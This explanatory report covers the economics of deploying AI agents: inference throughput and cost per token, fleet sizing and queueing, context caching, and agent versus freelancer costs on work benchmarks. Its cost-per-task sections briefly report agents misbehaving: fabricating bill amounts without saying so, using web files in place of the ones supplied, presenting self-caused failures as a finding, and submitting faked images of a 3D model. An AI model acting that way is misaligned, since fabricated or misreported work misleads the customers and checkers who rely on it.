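A provider can run a few fast copies, many slow ones, or something in between. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, reports what each choice cost in May 2026. The tests used GB200 chips, with inputs and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. Costs cover the hardware at $2.21 per chip-hour and count both input and output tokens.

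| Users at once | Chips | Users per chip | Tokens a second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 0.1 | 286 | $10.12 |
| 180 | 36 | 5 | 164 | $0.53 |
| 2,253 | 44 | 51 | 91 | $0.08 |
| 4,301 | 24 | 179 | 43 | $0.05 |
| 16,130 | 32 | 504 | 18 | $0.04 |

The fastest copies run 16 times as fast as the slowest and cost about 240 times as much per token. Most of the increase in cost comes at the fast end. Going from 18 to 43 tokens a second lowers output per chip by only 14 percent, so there is little reason to run copies at the slowest setting.

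Steinhardt's rule, which Aschenbrenner used to estimate how many fast researchers an AI company could run, implies that making copies ten times faster would cut total output to about a third. On today's hardware, the loss can be much larger. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising each copy's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut output per chip from 5,900 tokens a second to 200, about a thirtieth. But speeds that sounded ambitious in 2024 are now ordinary. A copy that writes 164 tokens a second runs at about 100 times Aschenbrenner's figure for human thought, and each GB200 in the table supports five such copies. A million copies would need 200,000 GB200s, if short inputs were enough for the work.

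Agents' inputs are rarely short, because their history grows with every step. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* notes that one step may also launch several short-lived helpers at once, each needing its own memory. Testers have therefore begun to replay recorded agent jobs. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that adds coding agents to a system until their speed or their wait for a first token misses a set target. Nvidia reports that, with inputs averaging 27,000 tokens, a GB300 chip supports 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second each, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. The gap probably overstates the difference between the chips, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 set-up and warns that it may have room to improve.

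The number of copies per chip drops quickly as jobs get longer and models get larger. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used program for running models, replayed coding sessions whose median input was 142,000 tokens. Twelve GB300s running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model in Nvidia's test, held 256 sessions, or about 21 per chip, at 58 tokens a second. With the larger Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, sixteen GB300s held only 48 sessions, or three per chip. These are the vLLM team's best configurations, and an ordinary customer's would probably hold fewer.

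### What the newest chips could supply

Epoch AI used its corrected model to estimate how many tokens a second all the GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate. These 3.4 million Blackwell chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 at 35 tokens a second or more per user, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

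The middle case, six billion tokens a second, is 21.6 trillion tokens an hour. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a rate for GPT-5 of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, the chips could do the work of 22 million to 216 million people at once.

| Input length (tokens) | Output a second (tokens) | Workers at 1 million tokens an hour | Workers at 100,000 tokens an hour |
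|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 72 million | 720 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 22 million | 216 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1.8 million | 18 million |

Since chips can run all day, each figure would triple if it counted people who work eight-hour shifts.

The conversion applies token use measured on GPT-5 to Kimi K2.6. The two models have similar scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, but such models can still differ greatly in how much they write before they answer. The rate also comes only from software tasks, and an AGI's rate could be quite different.

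The conversion also assumes that every chip runs workers around the clock. OpenAI used only about 44 percent of its compute to run models in 2025. If the owners of the Blackwell chips did the same, the middle estimate would fall to between 9.5 million and 95 million, and accounting for quiet hours would lower it further.

Another simplification makes the long-context estimate too low. Epoch AI modelled each request as a single exchange, so the chips process all 128,000 input tokens from scratch. In an agent's session, the chips have already processed nearly all of the input and can reuse the stored context. Epoch AI's long-context figure is about 19,000 tokens per chip per second, counting input and output. vLLM measured 83,000 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, including tokens that came from stored context, but only 11,800 on the larger Kimi K3, so a big enough model can cancel the gain from reusing context.

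Kimi K3 may be the better guide to today's leading models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) puts it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 and uses it as a stand-in for them. At three sessions per chip, the 3.4 million Blackwell chips would hold about 10 million sessions. A session writing continuously at 63 tokens a second would produce about 226,000 tokens an hour, so together the sessions would match roughly 2 million to 23 million workers. That is about a tenth of the middle estimate from Epoch AI's model. This estimate deserves more weight for the most capable systems because it comes from runs with a large model and contexts as long as agents use in practice, although GB200s have less memory than the GB300s in the test.

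Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, which would bring the middle case to about 20 billion tokens a second by the end of 2026.

### From a forecast to a number of chips

Each provider runs only some of the world's chips and has to decide how many to assign to a given model at a given hour. It starts from a forecast of how many sessions will be running. If customers start 500 sessions a minute and each lasts 20 minutes on average, an average of 10,000 will be running at once. In queueing theory, this average is called the offered load.

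The provider then divides the load by the number of sessions one replica can hold at the promised speed. A replica is one full set of weights on its own group of chips. On vLLM's figures, 10,000 sessions of Kimi K3 would need 209 replicas, or about 3,300 chips. The same number of DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions would need 40 replicas, or 480 chips. A faster service would need more replicas and more chips.

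Demand forecasts can be wrong, so providers also use automatic scaling, in which software adds replicas when a measure such as queue length passes a threshold and removes them when it falls. A new replica takes time to start because the software has to find free chips, load the weights and start the serving program. The replica also begins with no stored context. If weights load at 10 GB a second, loading Kimi K2.6 takes 50 seconds. Jobs that arrive in the meantime either wait in a queue or join the existing replicas and slow all the jobs running there. It makes sense to add capacity before the working day starts and use automatic scaling to correct forecast errors.

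A company that rents chips by the hour can return them at night, but one that owns them saves only some electricity. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied two weeks of agent traffic at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, which handles that traffic on more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6 percent of their daytime level, yet GPU power remained at 80 percent. Batching probably explains part of this, since a replica that serves a few users must fetch its weights as often as one that serves hundreds.

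Owners can also move chips to other work. SemiAnalysis points out that a provider can switch ordinary GPUs between prefill, cheap decoding and premium high-speed decoding from hour to hour, whereas a provider that buys chips built only for speed fixes the split when it buys them. Xiaomi and Z.ai both sell a high-speed tier that runs on ordinary GPUs.

### Why a large pool needs less slack

Even a perfect forecast of the average leaves random variation from minute to minute. If jobs arrive independently of one another, the number running at once has a standard deviation of about the square root of the average. This gives the square-root staffing rule:

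places needed = R + β√R

R is the offered load, and β is the number of standard deviations of load that the provider keeps as spare capacity. With β = 1, a load of 100 sessions needs 10 extra places (10 percent), and a load of 10,000 needs 100 (1 percent). In the standard queueing model, roughly 22 percent of new jobs would then have to wait for a place. Setting β to 2 doubles the spare capacity and cuts that share to about 3 percent.

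Sharing therefore saves hardware. If a hundred customers each ran a private fleet for a load of 100, they would need 11,000 places in total, while a provider that pooled their work would need 10,100. The saving is modest, about 8 percent, and a customer may think it worth giving up for guaranteed capacity.

The rule gives too little slack when jobs arrive together, as they would if firms hired copies by the batch. If every customer starts forty sessions at once, like the accounting firm with its forty batches of invoices, and they all finish at about the same time, a load of 10,000 sessions behaves like 250 independent jobs. The slack needed at β = 1 then rises from 1 percent to more than 6 percent. If one customer asks for a thousand copies for the afternoon, that request is ten times the 100 spare places. A provider could meet it only by taking chips from other work, spreading the start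 over several hours or asking for notice. Even a large pool does not average out demand that rises for everyone at nine in the morning.

Pooling also spreads load across replicas less evenly than the rule suggests. Wang and colleagues studied two clusters that serve a commercial coding agent on Alibaba's platform, where the top quarter of sessions used more than 80 percent of the tokens. They simulated a dispatcher that always sent the next request to the least busy replica. In a typical minute, the busiest replica still carried 1.5 to 1.7 times the average load.

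### Jobs that are hard to move or pause

A new session can go to any free place, but a session that is halfway through a job is harder to move because its context is stored in the memory of particular chips. This matters all the time because agents stop writing whenever they call a tool. *Astraea*, a scheduling system from late 2025, describes a discard strategy that frees the memory during the call and repeats the prefill afterwards, which wastes computation. Keeping the context in place avoids the repeated work but takes up memory that another copy could use. *Continuum* (2025) proposes a compromise that holds the context for a set time and then releases it.

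The chip determines how much memory is left for contexts. Quilici and colleagues compared servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro on two Blackwell chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50 percent more memory. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of stored context, nearly twice the B200 server's 22 million, because the weights take up the same space on both. With 384 sessions, the B300s already had 91 percent of the input in fast memory. The B200s had only 73 percent with 196 sessions and had to fetch nearly 20 percent more from slower memory.

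The best evidence on idle sessions is *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari et al., 2026), which analysed 17 million model calls made by Microsoft's Deep Research agent over eight days. If Microsoft kept each session's context in memory from start to finish, the model would be running for only 5.6 percent of that time. At the peak, 11,358 sessions would need about 500 TB, as much memory as 6,000 H100s have. The paper bases this estimate on the memory layout of Llama-2-70B, an older model, to protect confidential details. With a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, the sessions would need about a ninth as much memory.

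Waiting for a user's next message accounted for 93 percent of the idle time, though only 7 percent of the gaps. An agent that could finish its job without consulting anyone would therefore use memory far more efficiently. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found that sessions spent far longer idle than running in 24-hour records of a coding agent, a search agent and a general-purpose agent.

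A provider can drop most idle contexts with little extra recomputation. In Arya and colleagues' replay of the Microsoft data, discarding a context after an hour without activity cut the memory requirement by a factor of 3.6. The share of calls that had to process their context from scratch rose only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent. When memory was much tighter, storing idle contexts at lower precision worked better than deleting them.

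Moving a session to other chips takes more computation. When a session's next call went to the same group of chips, it could reuse 89 percent of its context on average, compared with 29 percent when it went to another group in the same region. This is a correlation, since sessions that move may differ from those that stay, but it is consistent with each group storing the contexts of its own sessions. A provider that wants to empty a group of chips for maintenance or a more urgent customer therefore has to wait for its sessions to end, copy their contexts to other chips, or process the text again.

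SMetric, a system by Wang and colleagues, is designed to reduce these costs. It sends each new session to a lightly loaded replica and moves it only when that replica can no longer answer in time. The new replica can then fetch the session's context from a shared store in ordinary memory. In tests on the Alibaba traffic, SMetric raised peak output by 9 to 15 percent over the best existing scheduler when each replica handled both prefill and decoding.

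### When a surge outlasts its cause

Reprocessing one lost context takes seconds, but if many sessions lose theirs at once, the extra work can delay the whole service. In *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on two H100-class chips, one for prefill and one for decoding. In normal operation, the system used a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and the median wait for a first token was about 0.2 seconds. The researchers then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes before returning it to normal.

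The system did not recover from the surge. The extra sessions filled the memory, so the chips discarded contexts that other sessions were about to need and had to process them again. That slowed every session, so more of them stayed open and filled the memory further. The median wait rose to about a minute. Over the next hour the system delivered 17 useful sessions, compared with 138 in a run without the surge. After a smaller surge of 33 percent, it recovered within twenty minutes.

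In a similar experiment with a burst of short sessions, ending the leftover sessions restored service within two minutes, which is strong evidence that the backlog was sustaining the failure. Automatic scaling might not have caught the problem in time, because the measures it usually uses, such as utilisation and queue length, showed plenty of spare capacity before the surge.

Two chips are a very small system, and random surges of 100 percent would be rare in a large pool. Lu and colleagues thinned traffic from Alibaba to the rate of a single deployment, and its busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16 to 49 percent. Their simulations suggest that surges of 25 to 50 percent can be enough when a system is already close to its limit. A customer who starts a thousand copies at once could cause a larger surge.

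One remedy, a system called BASIN, limits what customers can start on demand. It gives each session a fixed place in the order of service, admits it only when there is room for the longest context it is likely to build up, and turns away the excess. On real hardware, a simplified version did 1.2 to 1.7 times as much useful work as Continuum during surges. Under such a scheme, some of the thousand copies would start late or not at all, but those that started would finish at a reasonable speed.

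### Priorities, reservations and quiet hours

A provider can more easily decide who waits if customers have said in advance how much delay they can accept. According to Quilici and colleagues, live services for agents generally deliver the first token within 0.2 to 5 seconds for nine requests in ten. Batch jobs and very long-running agents can tolerate longer delays, so a provider can pack them more tightly onto its chips and charge less. A lawyer waiting for an answer and a firm that wants 4,000 invoices checked by morning can use the same weights at very different prices.

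Priorities also matter within a single replica, where a long new input can occupy the chips for many steps while short requests wait. vLLM let the short requests through by limiting each request to 512 input tokens per step. Total output rose by up to 93 percent, and the speed that at least nine in ten users received rose about 2.3-fold, but the long request waited longer.

A customer who cannot risk waiting can reserve capacity, paying for a fixed number of replicas whether or not it uses them. Interruptible capacity is cheap because the provider can take it back when a higher-priority customer arrives. It suits jobs that divide into short independent pieces, such as processing invoices one at a time. It is a poor fit for a copy that has read 300,000 tokens of evidence, because each interruption means either storing that context or paying to process it again.

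Overnight batches use chips that the provider has already paid for and that would otherwise sit idle. If demand on the fleet sized for 10,000 daytime sessions fell at night by the same proportion as Ant Group's, about 8,200 session slots would be free, which is some 66,000 hours of sessions over eight hours.

Demand from agents may eventually become steadier on its own. In the Ant Group data, software started 36 percent of tasks, and Zheng and colleagues found that these were spread more evenly over the day than tasks started by people. They were also lighter, with a median input of about 27,000 tokens against 52,000, and many were routine jobs that recurred every few minutes. The heaviest sessions still followed office hours, so for now a provider has to size its fleet for demand during the working day.

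## What AI work costs when measured task by task

A customer who hires copies pays for time on the chips but wants finished work. Researchers measure what finished work costs by giving people and agents the same tasks and comparing the quality, time and cost. Where they have recorded costs, a single attempt by an agent usually costs a small fraction of a person's fee. How much the customer saves overall depends on how often attempts succeed and how much it costs to check them.

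### People and agents on the same sixteen tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared freelancers with AI agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or building a company's landing page. By their count, these five skills cover 71.9 percent of the daily activities in 287 American occupations that use computers. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task, 48 in all, through the marketplace Upwork, and let them use any software. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. A program then checked each job at several stages.

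The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers', but on tasks that both completed correctly, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, or about seven minutes for an hour of a person's work. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. The researchers estimated costs for only one agent, OpenHands, which averaged $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. Those averages cover every attempt, including the ones that produced nothing usable.

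Some failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for other files instead. A customer would have to go back to the original documents to notice either failure.

The freelancers' own use of AI suggests how much time such checking takes. About a quarter of their recorded jobs involved AI tools. People who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than people who used none, while people who had AI do the whole task and then reviewed the result were 17.7 percent slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to time spent verifying and debugging, and partly to less skilled workers being more likely to hand over the whole task. The percentages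 imply that the slower group had only about three people, so the 17.7 percent figure is weak evidence.

### Scores on paid work

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are now several generations old, so newer tests give a better idea of how often agents succeed. One of the broadest is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which took tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP and based them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In these tests, the best models of 2025 were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished work. More reasoning, more context and a better harness all improved the results, though the first two also use more tokens.

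Agents did much worse on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which include architecture, animation and 3D modelling. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. In the first round, according to Tech Brew (2025), agents handed in corrupt or empty files, skipped parts of the instructions or produced shoddy work.

The best published score is still Fable 5's 16.1 percent, from July 2026. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on that round by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how a second agent helped by playing a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. US export controls interrupted the test, so Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6 percent.

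Agents do much better on office work in banking, law and consulting. In early 2026 Mercor, a company that builds tests with working professionals, launched APEX-Agents, a test whose tasks take several hours and require several applications. Data Phoenix reported that the best models then scored about 24 percent. By late September the top score on a revised version was 75.5 percent, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The revision makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

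Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models. Epoch AI had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Hong repeated the test with newer models in November, and none met the standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

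| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 16.1 percent accepted (July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5 percent (September 2026) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Graphics, research planning, data analysis and similar | 65 percent of requirements met, no task up to standard (October 2026) |

The most useful score for estimating costs is the share of results a paying client would accept, which the Remote Labor Index measures. An agent that meets two thirds of the requirements on every task may save a person some time, but someone still has to find and fix what it missed.

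### The cost of a usable result

Suppose a customer has an agent attempt a task, checks the result and starts again if it is not good enough. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a success rate of one half means two attempts on average, and a rate of one tenth means ten. The customer pays for checking every time, so

cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

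The Claude Sonnet 4 agent cost $2.39 per attempt. If, for example, checking each attempt takes $10 of somebody's time and half the attempts succeed, a usable result costs ($2.39 + $10) ÷ 0.5 = $24.78. That is one cent less than the freelancers' average fee, so almost none of the 90 percent saving remains. Checking accounts for $20 of the cost. The next table varies both assumptions.

| Checking, per attempt | 25 percent succeed | 50 percent succeed | 90 percent succeed |
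|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.56 | $4.78 | $2.66 |
| $2 | $17.56 | $8.78 | $4.88 |
| $10 | $49.56 | $24.78 | $13.77 |
| $20 | $89.56 | $44.78 | $24.88 |

If checking each attempt costs $10 and half the attempts succeed, a usable result would cost an average of $20 even if the agent were free. Better reliability or quicker checking would save the customer far more than cheaper tokens.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, since people's work needs checking too. If a freelancer's work also cost $10 to check and nine results in ten were usable, each usable result would cost $38.66, and the agent would still save more than a third.

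The formula flatters the agent in another way, because it treats every retry as a fresh chance. An agent that cannot read scanned bills will probably fail on the second attempt as well, and so will any other copy with the same weights. The sensible course is then to give a failed task to a person. If an attempt costs a, checking costs v, the success rate is p and the person charges h, the average cost is

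a + v + (1 − p)h

Trying the agent first saves money if (a + v) ÷ p is less than h, the same threshold as before. But it saves less, because the customer gains only on the tasks the agent gets right.

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison of AI costs with professionals' real fees. Its 240 projects were worth just over $144,000, or about $600 each. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, because its tokens cost more, and let the other models spend up to $50. If Fable 5 had used its full allowance on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $930. Opus 4.8, which had 8.3 percent of its projects accepted, would have cost about $600 per accepted project, the same as the professionals. Actual spending may have been well below the limits, so these figures are upper limits on what the attempts cost. They leave out the cost of checking the work, which would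 be substantial because a client would have to review all 240 of Fable 5's projects to find the fewer than 40 that were usable.

AI could in principle check the work cheaply, but when the Center for AI Safety tried this on the July results, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold, according to 新智元. In a 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. The AI client that sent work back for correction seemed to improve quality, so a weak checker can still be useful as long as nobody relies on its verdict.

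### How fast the same performance gets cheaper

The first term in the formula, the cost of an attempt, is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the five tests, the price of a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

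The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. If so, a firm that waited a year to start using a newly capable agent would save much more than one that waited from the third year to the fourth.

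Most other estimates show a slower decline. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates that cost-of-pass, which is the formula above without the checking, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Economists have also built price indices that hold capability constant across all the models on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a fall of about 70 percent a year, or 3.3-fold, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds about 40 percent. These indices follow typical list prices, whereas Epoch AI's figure assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears.

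All three of the slower estimates could be right for some customers, and even 40 percent a year is a steep fall. But the two indices measure the price per token, and the number of tokens used per task can rise. Zhu tried to correct for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tasks. The result was too uncertain to show whether the cost of those tasks had fallen or risen, mainly because the token counts all dated from the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's method does account for the number of tokens used, but it measures them on exam questions and games, which require little of the file handling and correction that make up much of an agent's work.

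If the $2.39 attempt became 13 times cheaper, it would cost 18 cents. But with $10 of checking per attempt and a 50 percent success rate, the cost of a usable result would fall only from $24.78 to $20.37. Customers also tend to spend the savings on better models, though some decide the best model is not worth the money. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2.

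### Longer tasks and the hourly cost of an agent

As agents take on longer jobs, they use more tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, use substantially more tokens per task than earlier models. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that tokens generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. He asked whether agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replaced.

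Ord used a chart from METR, which measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. He divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate. At their cheapest, Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with $120 for a software engineer. The rates rose steeply near the limit of what each model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would mean that agents could do long tasks some time before it was affordable to use them.

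The main objection to this method is that dividing the spending limit by the length of a typical task overstates what that task costs. The chart shows the horizon a model reaches under a given limit per task, and the limit has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks that raise the average. METR's records of individual runs give much lower figures. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. Recent models completed tasks near their horizon for about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and the percentage had not risen from one model to the next.

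Those figures cover only successful runs, which are probably the easier ones, and some reasoning models spent heavily on runs that failed. They are still better evidence than the chart because they measure actual spending. Ord warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. If an agent costs 3 percent of a person's fee per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs 6 percent of the fee before checking. If checking each attempt takes a fifth of the time that doing the job would, the total rises to 46 percent.

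Well beyond the horizon, low success rates become the main cost. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, models this with a half-life: an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, H. The cost per success then grows exponentially with the task's length, while a person's fee grows in proportion to it. If the agent charges c an hour and the person w, the two cost the same at a length of

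t = H × log₂(w ÷ c)

When the agent's cost, c, is 3 percent of the human wage, w, the agent is cheaper than a human for tasks up to about 5 half-lives long. Cutting c to a tenth extends that limit only to 8.4 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life, H, doubles the maximum task length. Stakenborg concludes that reliability matters much more than price.

The half-life applies when the agent gets no help until the end. With a half-life of two hours, an agent has a one in sixteen chance of completing an eight-hour job, so the customer pays for sixteen attempts on average, or 128 hours of agent work. If the job splits into four two-hour parts that somebody can check separately, each part takes two attempts on average, and the total is 16 hours. Many jobs don't split so neatly, and when one does, the customer also has to pay for an average of eight checks.

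Outside programming, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. 新智元 reports that the usual pattern, in which longer tasks are harder for AI, did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. Newer agents can also be both faster and more reliable than older ones. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating desktop software, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Dividing time by success rate, as the formula does with cost, gives about 55 minutes per success for Astra and 114 for Sol.

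### The parts of a job that tests leave out

In most of these tests, somebody has already decided what needs doing, written the instructions and collected the files, which can be much of the work in an ordinary job. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told reporters that people usually have to piece context together from chat messages, shared drives and other tools, which is why APEX-Agents spreads its information around. Bing Liu of Scale AI, which helped to create the Remote Labor Index, told Tech Brew that ambiguous briefs still challenged most of the leading models in 2025. The price of an attempt excludes the time a manager spends writing a clear brief. This omission probably favours the agent, because an employee who knows the firm needs less explanation.

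Scoring by checklist also misses useful work that nobody asked for. Two of the three freelancers who built a landing page for Wang and colleagues made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages worked only on laptops.

Few tests include handovers, changing priorities or an organisation's rules. ORGWorld is designed to include them by simulating nine-hour workdays. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of these workdays, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. This wide spread suggests that firms should be careful about assuming a cheaper model can substitute for the best one.

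A test also leaves out the cost of undetected mistakes. If one accepted result in fifty contains an error that later costs the customer $500, that adds $10 to the average cost of each result, more than four times the price of the Claude Sonnet 4 agent's attempt. A professional's work carries the same kind of risk, but the customer can sometimes recover the loss from the professional or an insurer.

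An AGI would by definition handle vague briefs and handovers about as well as a professional, so today's success rates are a poor guide to how often it would fail. Its cost per attempt is harder to predict. If it used ten times as much computing per task as the Claude Sonnet 4 agent did, at the same prices, each attempt would cost $23.90 and save the customer almost nothing on the freelancers' fee. That cost would fall back to $2.39 in about eleven months at Epoch AI's rate of decline, or in four and a half years at the 40 percent a year that Zhu measured for tokens.

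## Experiments on dividing work among many agents

Most of the tasks in those tests are small enough for one agent. A customer who hires a thousand copies for an afternoon has a bigger job, and a person or program has to decide which copy does what. Researchers have compared ways of dividing the work, mostly with teams of 30 agents or fewer. Teams do far better than a single agent on some kinds of work and far worse on others.

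### Five ways to assign work

The simplest method is to give several copies the same task and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the failures are unrelated, five copies have an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Making the attempts one after another would usually cost less, because the customer could stop at the first success, but running them together is faster. Every copy still does the whole task, so a long task takes as long as it would with one copy. Somebody also has to recognise the best result, although the copies can vote instead if the task has a single right answer. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) reported that adding copies generally improved performance on complex tasks, without any more elaborate method.

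An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a job, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. It has an overview of the job, so it can settle conflicts between workers, but it can also delay them all.

In a pipeline, each agent specialises in one stage, such as drafting, testing or reviewing. If drafting and testing take one minute each and reviewing takes three, a single item takes five minutes. With a steady supply, though, the pipeline finishes an item every three minutes, because reviewing is the slowest stage. The specialists often share the same weights and differ only in their instructions and tools, so the customer can easily add two more reviewers and finish an item every minute.

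Agents can also pick tasks from a shared list. When an agent finishes one task, it starts the next, so nobody has to predict how long each task will take. The list has to show which tasks are taken, or two agents may do the same one.

Finally, agents can bid for tasks, with a fixed rule to pick the winner. Bidding makes most sense when the agents differ in skill or cost, since copies of one model with the same instructions would all make roughly the same bid.

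### A large software change, from splitting to merging

Suppose a company wants to switch its software to a new payment service, which means changing 300 files. The orchestrator first reads the code and lists the steps, noting which depend on others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models jobs this way, as a graph in which a step becomes ready only after every step it depends on is finished. One worker has to write the shared code that talks to the payment service before others can update the files that use it. Many steps then become ready at once. The orchestrator starts a worker on each, with instructions and the relevant files. Each worker also gets a private copy of the code, so that its half-finished edits can't break another worker's tests.

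Each worker edits its files, runs the tests and returns the changes with a short summary. The orchestrator merges the changes into the main version and tests the whole program. If two workers edited the same lines, software can detect the conflict. A mismatch is harder to notice if one worker recorded prices in dollars and another in cents, since each worker's own tests may pass. The orchestrator has to find the mismatch, choose one convention and send some of the files back. Once the full tests pass, a person reviews and approves the change.

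With enough workers, merging their changes can become the slowest step. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes how Cursor, which makes coding software, had swarms of agents build the database program SQLite from scratch. Cursor built its own system for recording and combining the agents' changes, and Lin discusses failures that appear at 1,000 changes a second. At that rate, a merge step that took one second per change would process only one change in a thousand. Lin reports that a newer swarm with better coordination produced work of similar quality to an older one's at a fraction of the cost. Cursor has an interest in this result, but the comparison is useful because both swarms had the same task.

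### The limit on speed

Steps that have to happen in order limit how much time extra copies can save. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If a share p of a job can run in parallel and n copies divide that share evenly, the job gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

Suppose the payment project would take one copy 100 hours, including ten hours of planning, shared code and merging that can't be divided among copies. A hundred copies would finish the other 90 hours of work in 54 minutes, so the whole project would take 10.9 hours, about 9 times faster than with one copy. Adding 900 more copies would save only another 49 minutes. The project would take at least ten hours with any number of copies, so the speed-up can't exceed 10 times.

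| Copies | Half the job is parallel | 90 percent is parallel | 99 percent is parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The law assumes that extra copies create no extra work. If each copy added three minutes of merging to the ten hours, the fastest team would have about 42 copies and take a little over 14 hours. A thousand copies would take 60 hours. Several orchestrators could merge in parallel, but they would then have to reconcile their results.

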